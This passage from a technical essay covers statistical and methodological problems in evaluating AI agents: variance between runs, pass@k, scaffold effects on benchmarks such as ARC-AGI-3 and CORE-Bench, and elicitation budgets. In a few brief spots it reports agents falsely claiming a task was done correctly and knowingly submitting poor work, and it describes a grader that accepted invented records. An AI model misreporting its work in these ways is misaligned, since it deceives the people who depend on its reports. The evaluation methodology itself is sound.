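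These numbers hold only if the testers decide in advance how many runs to do. A tester who keeps running an agent until it succeeds fourteen times in a row will eventually get that streak, even if the agent's success rate is 60%.

### Why identical runs end differently

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three openly available models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 transcripts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and a single run could have given a score anywhere between the two.

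Scores varied even with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. Qwen3-32B's score in one scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, and this can change a token. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the runs then diverge.

In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B began a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites, with the same 93 tokens. In one run it then wrote that it would search for a particular class, and searched a single file. In the other it wrote that it would check the source code, and searched a whole directory. The run with the narrower search failed because the new code ended up in the wrong place, while the other succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences,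 but did not test this.

Averaging a score over 500 tasks evens out much of the luck on each one, which a single run of one long task cannot do. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in 23 real business applications. One task was to approve an expense claim in one program, record and pay the bill in another, and log the work in a third. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs of this task, although the testers restored the software to the same starting state each time. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.21, 0.68 and 0.

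These scores give partial credit, so 0.80 means the agent earned four-fifths of the available points, not that it succeeds 80% of the time. Shi and colleagues also chose the examples to illustrate variation, and other agents were steadier. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, scored 0.10 on the expense task in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.80 on that task, but its single run doesn't show whether it would have repeated that score or dropped to 0.10 like Qwen.

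### pass@k and pass^k

Whether such variation matters depends on how people use the agent. The relevant figure is pass@k if a user can try several times and keep one good result, and pass^k if every attempt has to work.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts succeed, called pass^k, is p^k. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 30% success rate therefore has a pass@5 of 83% and a pass^5 of about 0.2%.

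Testers do not know p, and putting the observed share of successes into these formulas gives estimates that are wrong on average. The usual method is to count groups of runs. Suppose an agent has succeeded in c of m runs, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(m, k) ways to pick k of the runs. In C(m − c, k) of them every run is a failure, and in C(c, k) every run is a success. The estimates are therefore:

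pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

With 3 successes in 10 runs, as in AISI's test, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. Thirty-five of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3, the share with at least one success, is 85/120, or 71%. One group contains only successes, so pass^3, the share with only successes, is 1/120, or 0.8%. With 6 successes in 10 runs, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. On a benchmark, testers calculate both figures for each task and then average them across tasks.

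A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes. Retrying helps much less when checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Claude Opus 4.6 ended the expense task by reporting that the bill had the correct date, although it still had the wrong one.

### When runs are not independent

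Multiplying probabilities is valid only if runs are **independent**, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chance of success in another. The intervals and the table above also assume that the success rate stays the same throughout. On long tasks these assumptions can fail in several ways:

- A website is down for an afternoon, and all the runs in progress fail together.
- An agent leaves files or notes behind, and the next run starts from them.
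- Testers repair the set-up after each failure, as they did between the dry runs of CRUX #1, so later runs have a better chance.
- The company that supplies the model changes it partway through.

When runs share causes of success or failure, ten of them carry less information than ten independent runs. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten runs carry about as much information as three and a half independent runs.

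The steps within a run can depend on one another even when separate runs are independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) point out that pass^k equals p^k only for independent runs, and report that their data violate this assumption. But their evidence is that an agent that takes a wrong step tends to persist in the error. This makes long runs more likely to fail, but the runs can still be independent of one another.

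### Variation between runs and between tasks

An average success rate of 50% could describe an agent with an even chance on every task, or one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Repeating the runs distinguishes these cases. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts (pass@1) in one scaffold. If its chance had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in five attempts (pass@5) on about 88% of tasks and in all five (pass^5) on about 0.5%. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. The model therefore solved some tasks reliably and many almost never, so retrying helped far less than it would have if all tasks had been equally hard.

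The same pattern appears in METR's tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, where only about a third of tasks had both successes and failures. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs per task would have produced such mixed results on about 97% of the tasks.

Running the same task more times reduces the uncertainty about that task, but only testing more tasks can reduce the uncertainty about tasks in general. A hundred runs of the App Store task would give a good estimate of how often the agent can publish a breathing-exercise app, but little evidence about whether it can publish a game.

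METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide mainly because few of METR's tasks are that long. Running each of those tasks sixty times instead of six would measure the model's success rate on them more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well they represent other work of the same length.

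Variation between tasks is easy to mistake for variation between runs. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each in two scaffolds, and calculated how much the variance in success grew from short to long tasks. It more than doubled for the four strongest models. They interpret this as run-to-run variability and conclude that capable models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks. But they define the variance across tasks, so a model that always solved the same half of the long tasks would have a high variance even though its results never changed between runs.

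Their averages are easier to interpret. In the simpler scaffold, success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to about 52% on tasks of two hours or more, which are still short compared with a task of several days. The decline also depended on the type of work. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### Planning a comparison

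The chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size is its **power**. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs, n, that each of two agents needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the difference the testers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs. The constants z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated risks of a false alarm and a miss. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. With the typical σ of 1.5 points in their data, detecting a two-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and a one-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs needed.

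By the same formula, one run per agent is enough to detect a ten-point difference when a run consists of one attempt at each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. With a single long task that the agents complete about half the time, σ is close to 50 points, and detecting a ten-point difference takes nearly 400 runs of each agent. Testers of long tasks can therefore realistically detect only very large differences.

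Giving both agents the same tasks lets testers compare them task by task, which largely cancels out the difficulty of each task, but the result of a single run still depends partly on luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. In one run, one configuration led by 0.054 points on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three repeats of each, the average lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Both configurations scored 0.800 every time on the task that had produced the 0.300 lead.

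Jarmak recommends choosing, before the test, the smallest difference that would change a decision, and using a pilot to estimate how much scores vary. The testers then know in advance which differences they could miss, so they can learn something from finding no larger difference, even though a null result would mean very little if the test were too small.

### Selection among attempts

All of these calculations use the total number of attempts, which readers of a published success often do not know. If an agent's success rate is 5%, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. If the testers publish only that success, readers cannot tell it from a success on the first try. Treating it as one success in one run gives an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate, whereas one success in twenty runs gives about 0.1% to 25%.

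The published record can contain a success and no mention of the failures even if nobody hides anything. Twenty teams might each make one attempt, and only the one that succeeds writes about it. Or one team might try an agent on twenty different tasks and describe only the most impressive result.

Missing runs can also distort an average. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models that they were using for free reached a daily limit after finishing the short tasks but not the long ones. This raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers noticed the problem and paid for access in the main study.

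With graded scores, picking the best attempt inflates the result even when every attempt scores above zero. For four models on SaaS-Bench, counting the best of three runs instead of a single run raised the average score by about 8 points. The best-of-three score is a fair measure of what three attempts can achieve, but comparing it with another model's single-run score is misleading.

Selection does much less damage to an existence claim. If an agent's twentieth attempt at a compiler works, the compiler exists, but the stated budget must include the nineteen failures. At $20,000 an attempt, the accurate description would be "an agent can build this compiler for about $400,000, given somebody who can recognise the version that works."

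### Accuracy and reliability

Higher average scores do not necessarily bring more repeatable results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models released over about two years. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. For each task they calculated a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

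Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. A broader measure of reliability covered consistency, how well agents coped with changed conditions, and how accurately they estimated their chances of having succeeded. Newer models had improved moderately on this measure in τ-bench and barely in GAIA, while their accuracy on the tasks had risen much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task.

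Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that fails every time, so a weak model can look consistent because most tasks are beyond it. As the model improves, it starts to solve some of those tasks occasionally, and its score falls. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated consistency from accuracy, so neither figure is informative without the other. Their study also used only one scaffold per benchmark and tasks much shorter than the projects described earlier, so it cannot establish how consistent agents are over days of work.

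How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the results. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. If its runs are independent, such an agent succeeds at ten jobs in a row only 35% of the time.

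## Measuring how much the scaffold contributes

Repeated runs can show how often an agent succeeds, but not how much the model and the scaffold each contribute. Separating the two requires running the same model in more than one scaffold. Researchers need to do this if they want to credit a new model with an improvement or predict how it will perform in a different scaffold.

### Changing one part at a time

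Testers fix the model version, the tasks, the grader and the budget, change one component of the scaffold, and run the agent several times with and without the change. In the rainfall example, they could run the agent ten times with its notes file and ten times without it. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference in success rates is the effect of the notes file on that model.

Another model might gain more or less from the notes file. To find out, testers use a **crossed design**, in which they run every model in every scaffold. Suppose model A succeeds on 40% of tasks without a notes file and 60% with one, while model B succeeds on 50% and 55%. The file adds 20 percentage points for A and 5 for B. The 15-point difference between these gains is the **interaction** between model and scaffold. It puts A ahead when both models have the file, although B leads without it. If the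 file had added 20 points for both models, B would still lead.

The budget is the hardest part to hold fixed. A scaffold that consults several copies of the model before each step uses more tokens per step than a simple loop, so it may complete fewer steps within the same token limit.

### ARC-AGI-3

A well-documented case comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzles people find easy. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to learn from its own moves what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation made 25 public games as a demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

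An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with a fairly efficient human tester:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human on a level scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating the human is capped. Because the ratio of human to agent actions is squared, a modest gain in efficiency can raise the score a great deal. An agent that cut its actions from twice the human's to 1.25 times would raise its score from 25% to 64% without finishing any more levels.

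ARC Prize calls its scaffolds harnesses. Its original official harness was deliberately minimal. It gave the model no tools and a prompt of five short sentences, which told the model to win the game and informed it that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn".

### What an agent loses between turns

Current models usually produce private reasoning before their visible reply. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders investigated a poor official score of 7.8% for the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and found two features of the harness that weakened the agent's memory.

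First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time.

Second, the harness used **rolling truncation**, which deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 pictures. ARC Prize designed the first level of each game as a tutorial, and in a long game the truncation would delete that level first.

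OpenAI's researchers changed both features. With **retained reasoning**, the model's private reasoning stays in the history, so it can continue an earlier plan. With **compaction**, the software summarises the history when it grows too long, and the model continues from the summary, which can keep a rule learned on the first level after the pictures of that level are gone. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which the leaderboard showed no leading model getting past the first.

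This is good evidence that the memory settings mattered, but it doesn't show how much each one contributed. OpenAI published scores only with both settings off and with both on. A full crossed design would also include retained reasoning with truncation, and discarded reasoning with compaction. In a smaller change, the researchers set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. They consider the two nearly equivalent because their software counts each grid cell as one token. They do not report how many runs each score is based on.

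### Twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize later tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward nothing except any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's provider, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

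| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

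The best scores in the two harnesses are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 to 81 points.

The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Raising effort from low to max added 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter, an interaction of 44.6 points. Much of this is a ceiling effect, because Astra already scored 98% with low effort in the Provider Adapter. Effort might matter in both harnesses on harder games, so these results are not evidence that it is useless once a model has a good memory.

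The differences within the Provider Adapter column mean very little. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the whole range, from 96.7% to 99.9%, is less than two games.

At the bottom of the Standard column, Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it does some of its thinking in private and then loses it. ARC Prize does not report testing this. A technical failure could also have lowered one of the scores, since tasks without a full output count as incorrect, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

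Chance is a third possibility, and a second run of the low-effort cell would help to rule it out. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so each cell in the table presumably rests on one attempt at each game. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, yet even the cheapest cell cost $17,332. Either the foundation waived its cap or some cells combine several runs, and the published figures do not show which.

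A gap of 17.7 points amounts to almost ten games, so it would take considerable luck to produce it by chance. The evidence for the Provider Adapter's overall advantage is much stronger, because the advantage appeared at all six effort levels and was never smaller than 36 points.

### Comparing Astra with Sol

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, while Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many reports of Astra's launch compared the two scores as though a better model accounted for the whole increase, and the article admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

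| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, but on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, an eightfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. Of the 92.1 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, 54.9 come from changing the model within the Standard harness, and 37.2 from then changing Astra's harness and, slightly, its effort level. Changing Sol's harness first would probably give a different split, but calculating it would require Sol's score on the semi-private games with the better memory settings, and the 38.3% is not a substitute for that score.

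Scores on the public and semi-private games are not directly comparable because the two sets may differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's documents conflict on which is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, whereas ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test fit the first description. The same problem affects the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which compares Sol's 38.3% with an official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those two scores come from different harnesses and probably different games, so they do not establish which model is better.

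### One interface or deployment settings

ARC Prize uses a minimal interface because it wants to measure how a system handles problems nobody prepared it for. Someone who knows the games can build useful strategies into a harness, and the score then reflects that person's intelligence as well as the model's. Human testers also solved the games without a briefing or outside tools. Giving every model the same interface lets the foundation compare companies without deciding how much special software to allow each one.

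The foundation had tested this concern before the benchmark's release. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on all the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, up from zero without one. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The evidence is less clear than that, because TR87 was not one of the three games used to build the harnesses either. But since a harness can raise a score from zero to nearly perfect on one game and make no difference on another, an average gain across a few games is a poor guide to the gain on others.

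OpenAI argues that its models are trained and sold with retained reasoning and compaction, so a score without them measures a set-up that few users would choose. Giving every model the same interface also affects them unequally, because a model that does most of its thinking in private loses more when its earlier reasoning is discarded than one that thinks in its visible replies. Human testers remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

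In ARC Prize's defence, the prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over, so the model could write down whatever it needed. Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its own compact shorthand, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise than other models' notes. That may help explain why Astra did so much better than Sol in the same minimal harness.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted part of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for it. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings means they are not tested on equal terms, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores under separate labels.

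The Standard score suits a researcher who wants to know which company's model copes best when it has to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter score suits a business planning to use Astra through OpenAI's interface, because the business will have the same memory features. Neither score measures a model on its own, since even a minimal harness needs rules for how much history to keep and how to handle a badly formatted reply. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, its software asks again when a structured reply is invalid, but a harness that counted the reply as a wasted turn would be just as simple.

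In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help.

### CORE-Bench Hard

On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold affected a model's memory of a game. CORE-Bench Hard tests work closer to ordinary research. An agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper, installs its dependencies, runs it, and answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project hosted at Princeton University, ran the 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, its own general scaffold for this benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%.

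Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the compiler project, then told the HAL team that the same model did much better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The team spent three days checking his results. Its announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports a score of 78%, which rose to 95% after corrections to the grading.

The rise from 42% to 95% combines two changes. The first was a new scaffold, which took Opus 4.5 from 19 successes to 35 under the same grading. The HAL team then changed the grading, keeping the scaffold fixed, because some of the grader's ranges rejected tiny rounding differences and some questions had more than one valid reading. The team accepted the agent's answers to eight such tasks and removed a ninth task, whose data were no longer online, which left 42 successes in 44 tasks. The net gain was seven successes rather than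 eight, presumably because one of the affected tasks had already counted as a success.

The announcement does not give a corrected score for CORE-Agent, which might also have gained from fairer grading. Even if it had gained all eight regraded tasks, CORE-Agent would have reached 27 of 44, or 61%, and Claude Code would still lead by 34 points. The grading errors therefore cannot fully explain the gap between the two scaffolds.

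The HAL team had comparable results for three other Claude models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |

Of the four models, Opus 4.1 did best in CORE-Agent and worst in Claude Code, so a team that used the CORE-Agent results to choose a model for Claude Code would have picked the worst one.

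All of these scores come from single runs, as the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* shows, and each task is worth 2.2 points. The fall for Opus 4.1 is four tasks and could easily be chance. The interaction between model and scaffold is less likely to be chance, because the change in Opus 4.5's score was 44 points higher than the change in Opus 4.1's, which is about three standard errors if the four results are independent. Reasoning effort was not quite constant, since the CORE-Agent scores for the two Sonnet models match runs at a high reasoning setting. This difference is unlikely to explain the jump for Opus 4.5, which the leaderboard also lists at 42% with high effort.

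The HAL team was unsure what caused the pattern. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. To separate these explanations, testers could run Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent with only the detailed instructions removed. The team had initially assumed that one scaffold could serve all models fairly, but concluded that this might no longer hold.

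### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

Given such a result, METR's time horizons might look too low, because METR mostly uses two general scaffolds of its own. To test this, METR measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To compare the horizons, it bootstrapped its data, redrawing it at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

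Opus 4.5 was limited to 8 million tokens in each scaffold. This could have hidden an advantage for Claude Code, where the model's results had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

METR also read transcripts from tasks on which the new scaffolds did much worse, to check whether its own set-up was at fault. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, which made the scaffolds look weaker than they were. METR rescored those runs.

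The transcripts suggest why well-developed products did not do better. Companies design Claude Code and Codex mainly for use with a person who checks in occasionally, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

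METR did not show that the scaffolds are equally good. Its researcher thought that small changes to how METR ran Claude Code and Codex might bring moderate improvements, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two. METR's preliminary figures also suggest that its own scaffolds suit different models, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR's standard measurements had used the better scaffold for each model, which made them harder to beat.

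Both studies included Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, but the scaffold made a large difference in HAL's study and none that METR could detect in its own. The tasks differed, and so did the scaffolds used for comparison, which matters because a scaffold's effect is always relative to another scaffold. HAL compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent, which may have limited the model's performance, while METR compared it with a simple loop that apparently did not. The results so far fit the view that scaffolds matter most when one of them lacks something the model needs, such as its memory, and much less when both provide a working loop and suitable tools.

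### Scaffolds that do the model's work

A scaffold can also do so much that the choice of model hardly matters. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi, another leading model, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8.

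The grader had a separate fault. It checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own description of it, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with neither repair, each repair alone, and both. When they repaired only the grader, the models still tied because the scaffold was doing the work for them. When they repaired only the scaffold, the grader hid or distorted the differences between models. In a wider test of eight models with both repairs, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models. Someone who tried only one repair at a time could have concluded that neither fault mattered much.

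Leaving all the work to the model also causes a problem, because a weak model may handle the faults correctly and then fail to copy out the long list of records. Zhang and colleagues tried an intermediate scaffold that left the model to decide only whether to retry or skip after a fault. The models never chose to skip in 120 attempts, so this version could not be used to measure how well they decided.

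Scores can depend on the scaffold even when the grader is sound. Zhang and colleagues tested the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades outcomes. Switching among them changed the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models.

### Dividing up the variation

Scaffolds mattered a great deal in some of these cases and hardly at all in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each happens. It analyses 30,859 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks and 13 others using generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

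When testers want to rank models, the reliability of the ranking on one benchmark is:

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance due to models being good at different tasks, and MS is the variance due to models suiting different scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, including luck. The number of tasks is t, and the number of scaffolds is s. A value near 1 means the ranking would probably hold with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, and a value near 0 means the ranking reflects the particular tasks and scaffolds used.

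The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect leaves the ranking unchanged. A scaffold distorts the ranking only when it helps some models more than others, which is the interaction between model and scaffold, MS.

Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain t but not MS/s, so reliability cannot exceed M / (M + MS/s) even with infinitely many tasks. If MS equaled M, the limit would be 50% with one scaffold and 80% with four. On HAL's web-browsing benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

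A leaderboard can rank combinations of model and scaffold reliably but be nearly useless for ranking the models themselves. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents, where the scaffold is part of what testers want to measure, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest figure was 0.151, for Online-Mind2Web, and the highest was 0.852, for CORE-Bench Hard, where the order of four Claude models changed so much. The high figure is possible because their CORE-Bench data cover 34 models, many of them far weaker than the Claude models, and any reasonable scaffold will rank a very strong model above a very weak one. Two scaffolds can agree on that broad order and still rank the top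 four models differently, and most buyers would be choosing among those four. Hardy and colleagues therefore advise estimating reliability again whenever the group of models changes.

These estimates are rough because each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Scaffolds can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model.

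For claims about models in general, extra money is often better spent on more scaffolds or more varied benchmarks than on more tasks of the same kind. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Few teams could afford a crossed design on a long task. Testing two models in two scaffolds, with ten runs of each combination, would take 40 runs and cost about $800,000 if each run cost as much as the C compiler. Testers can cross models and scaffolds on shorter tasks instead, but this could miss the differences that matter most on long ones. Rolling truncation has no effect until the history outgrows the limit, so two scaffolds that handle memory very differently could score the same on a one-hour task and diverge on the second day of a two-week project. A team with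 one long run in one scaffold can make a claim about that combination of model and scaffold, but it hasn't measured how much the model contributed.

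## Choosing the prompt, settings and budget

After choosing a scaffold, testers must decide how to word the prompt, how much private reasoning to allow, how many tokens the agent may use and how large a computer to give it. Elicitation is a search through these options. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

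If testers stop trying new prompts, settings and budgets too soon, they can underestimate the model's ability, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have turned failures into successes. They can also overestimate it if they keep adjusting the prompt on the tasks they later report, because they then choose lucky runs and tricks that work only on those tasks.

If a team tries ten equally good prompts on twenty tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, the scores will differ by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of the ten scores will overstate the agent's success rate by 17 points on average. On a 500-task benchmark with the typical 1.5-point spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, choosing the best of ten adds only about 2 points. With a single long task and a 30% success rate, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the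 ten prompts succeeds, and the team may then credit that prompt's wording.

### Tuning first, scoring afterwards

Advice from METR and AISI, together with the budget studies below, suggests the following procedure:

1. Set aside some development tasks that resemble the scored tasks but are separate from them.
2. Start from a simple baseline, read the transcripts of failed runs and fix the most important causes.
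3. Before the scored runs, write down the model version, prompt, tools, settings and budget, and then leave them alone.
4. When comparing models, spend the same effort on each.
5. Plot success against tokens or cost, and raise the budget until the curve flattens.
6. Record every configuration, including those that did worse.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which don't reflect the ability under test, from "real" ones. Testers may correct a spurious failure, even during the scored runs, by patching it, fixing the cause and running again, or counting the run as a success. They should try hard to eliminate real failures on the development tasks, but must count any that remain against the agent.

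When the whole test is one long project, there are few separate tasks for developing the set-up. CRUX #1 rehearsed on the same app it later submitted. This is reasonable for an existence claim, because the aim was to find out what the agent could do with good preparation, but it gives no estimate of how the set-up would perform on an unfamiliar app.

Testers can make the third step checkable by publishing their plan in advance. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations. Plans often change, but a published plan makes the changes visible. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned to let every model use private reasoning, but switched it off because the cost was unpredictable. He also planned to give every scaffold the same tools, but one ran with different ones. He reported both changes, and the second affects how to read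 his main result.

### Plotting success against budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of token budgets so far. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that its answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and the scaffold summarised the history when it grew too long. The researchers chose not to tune for individual benchmarks, so their results show what simple methods can achieve.

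The table shows the average gain from increasing the budget from the largest commonly used to the largest tested. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
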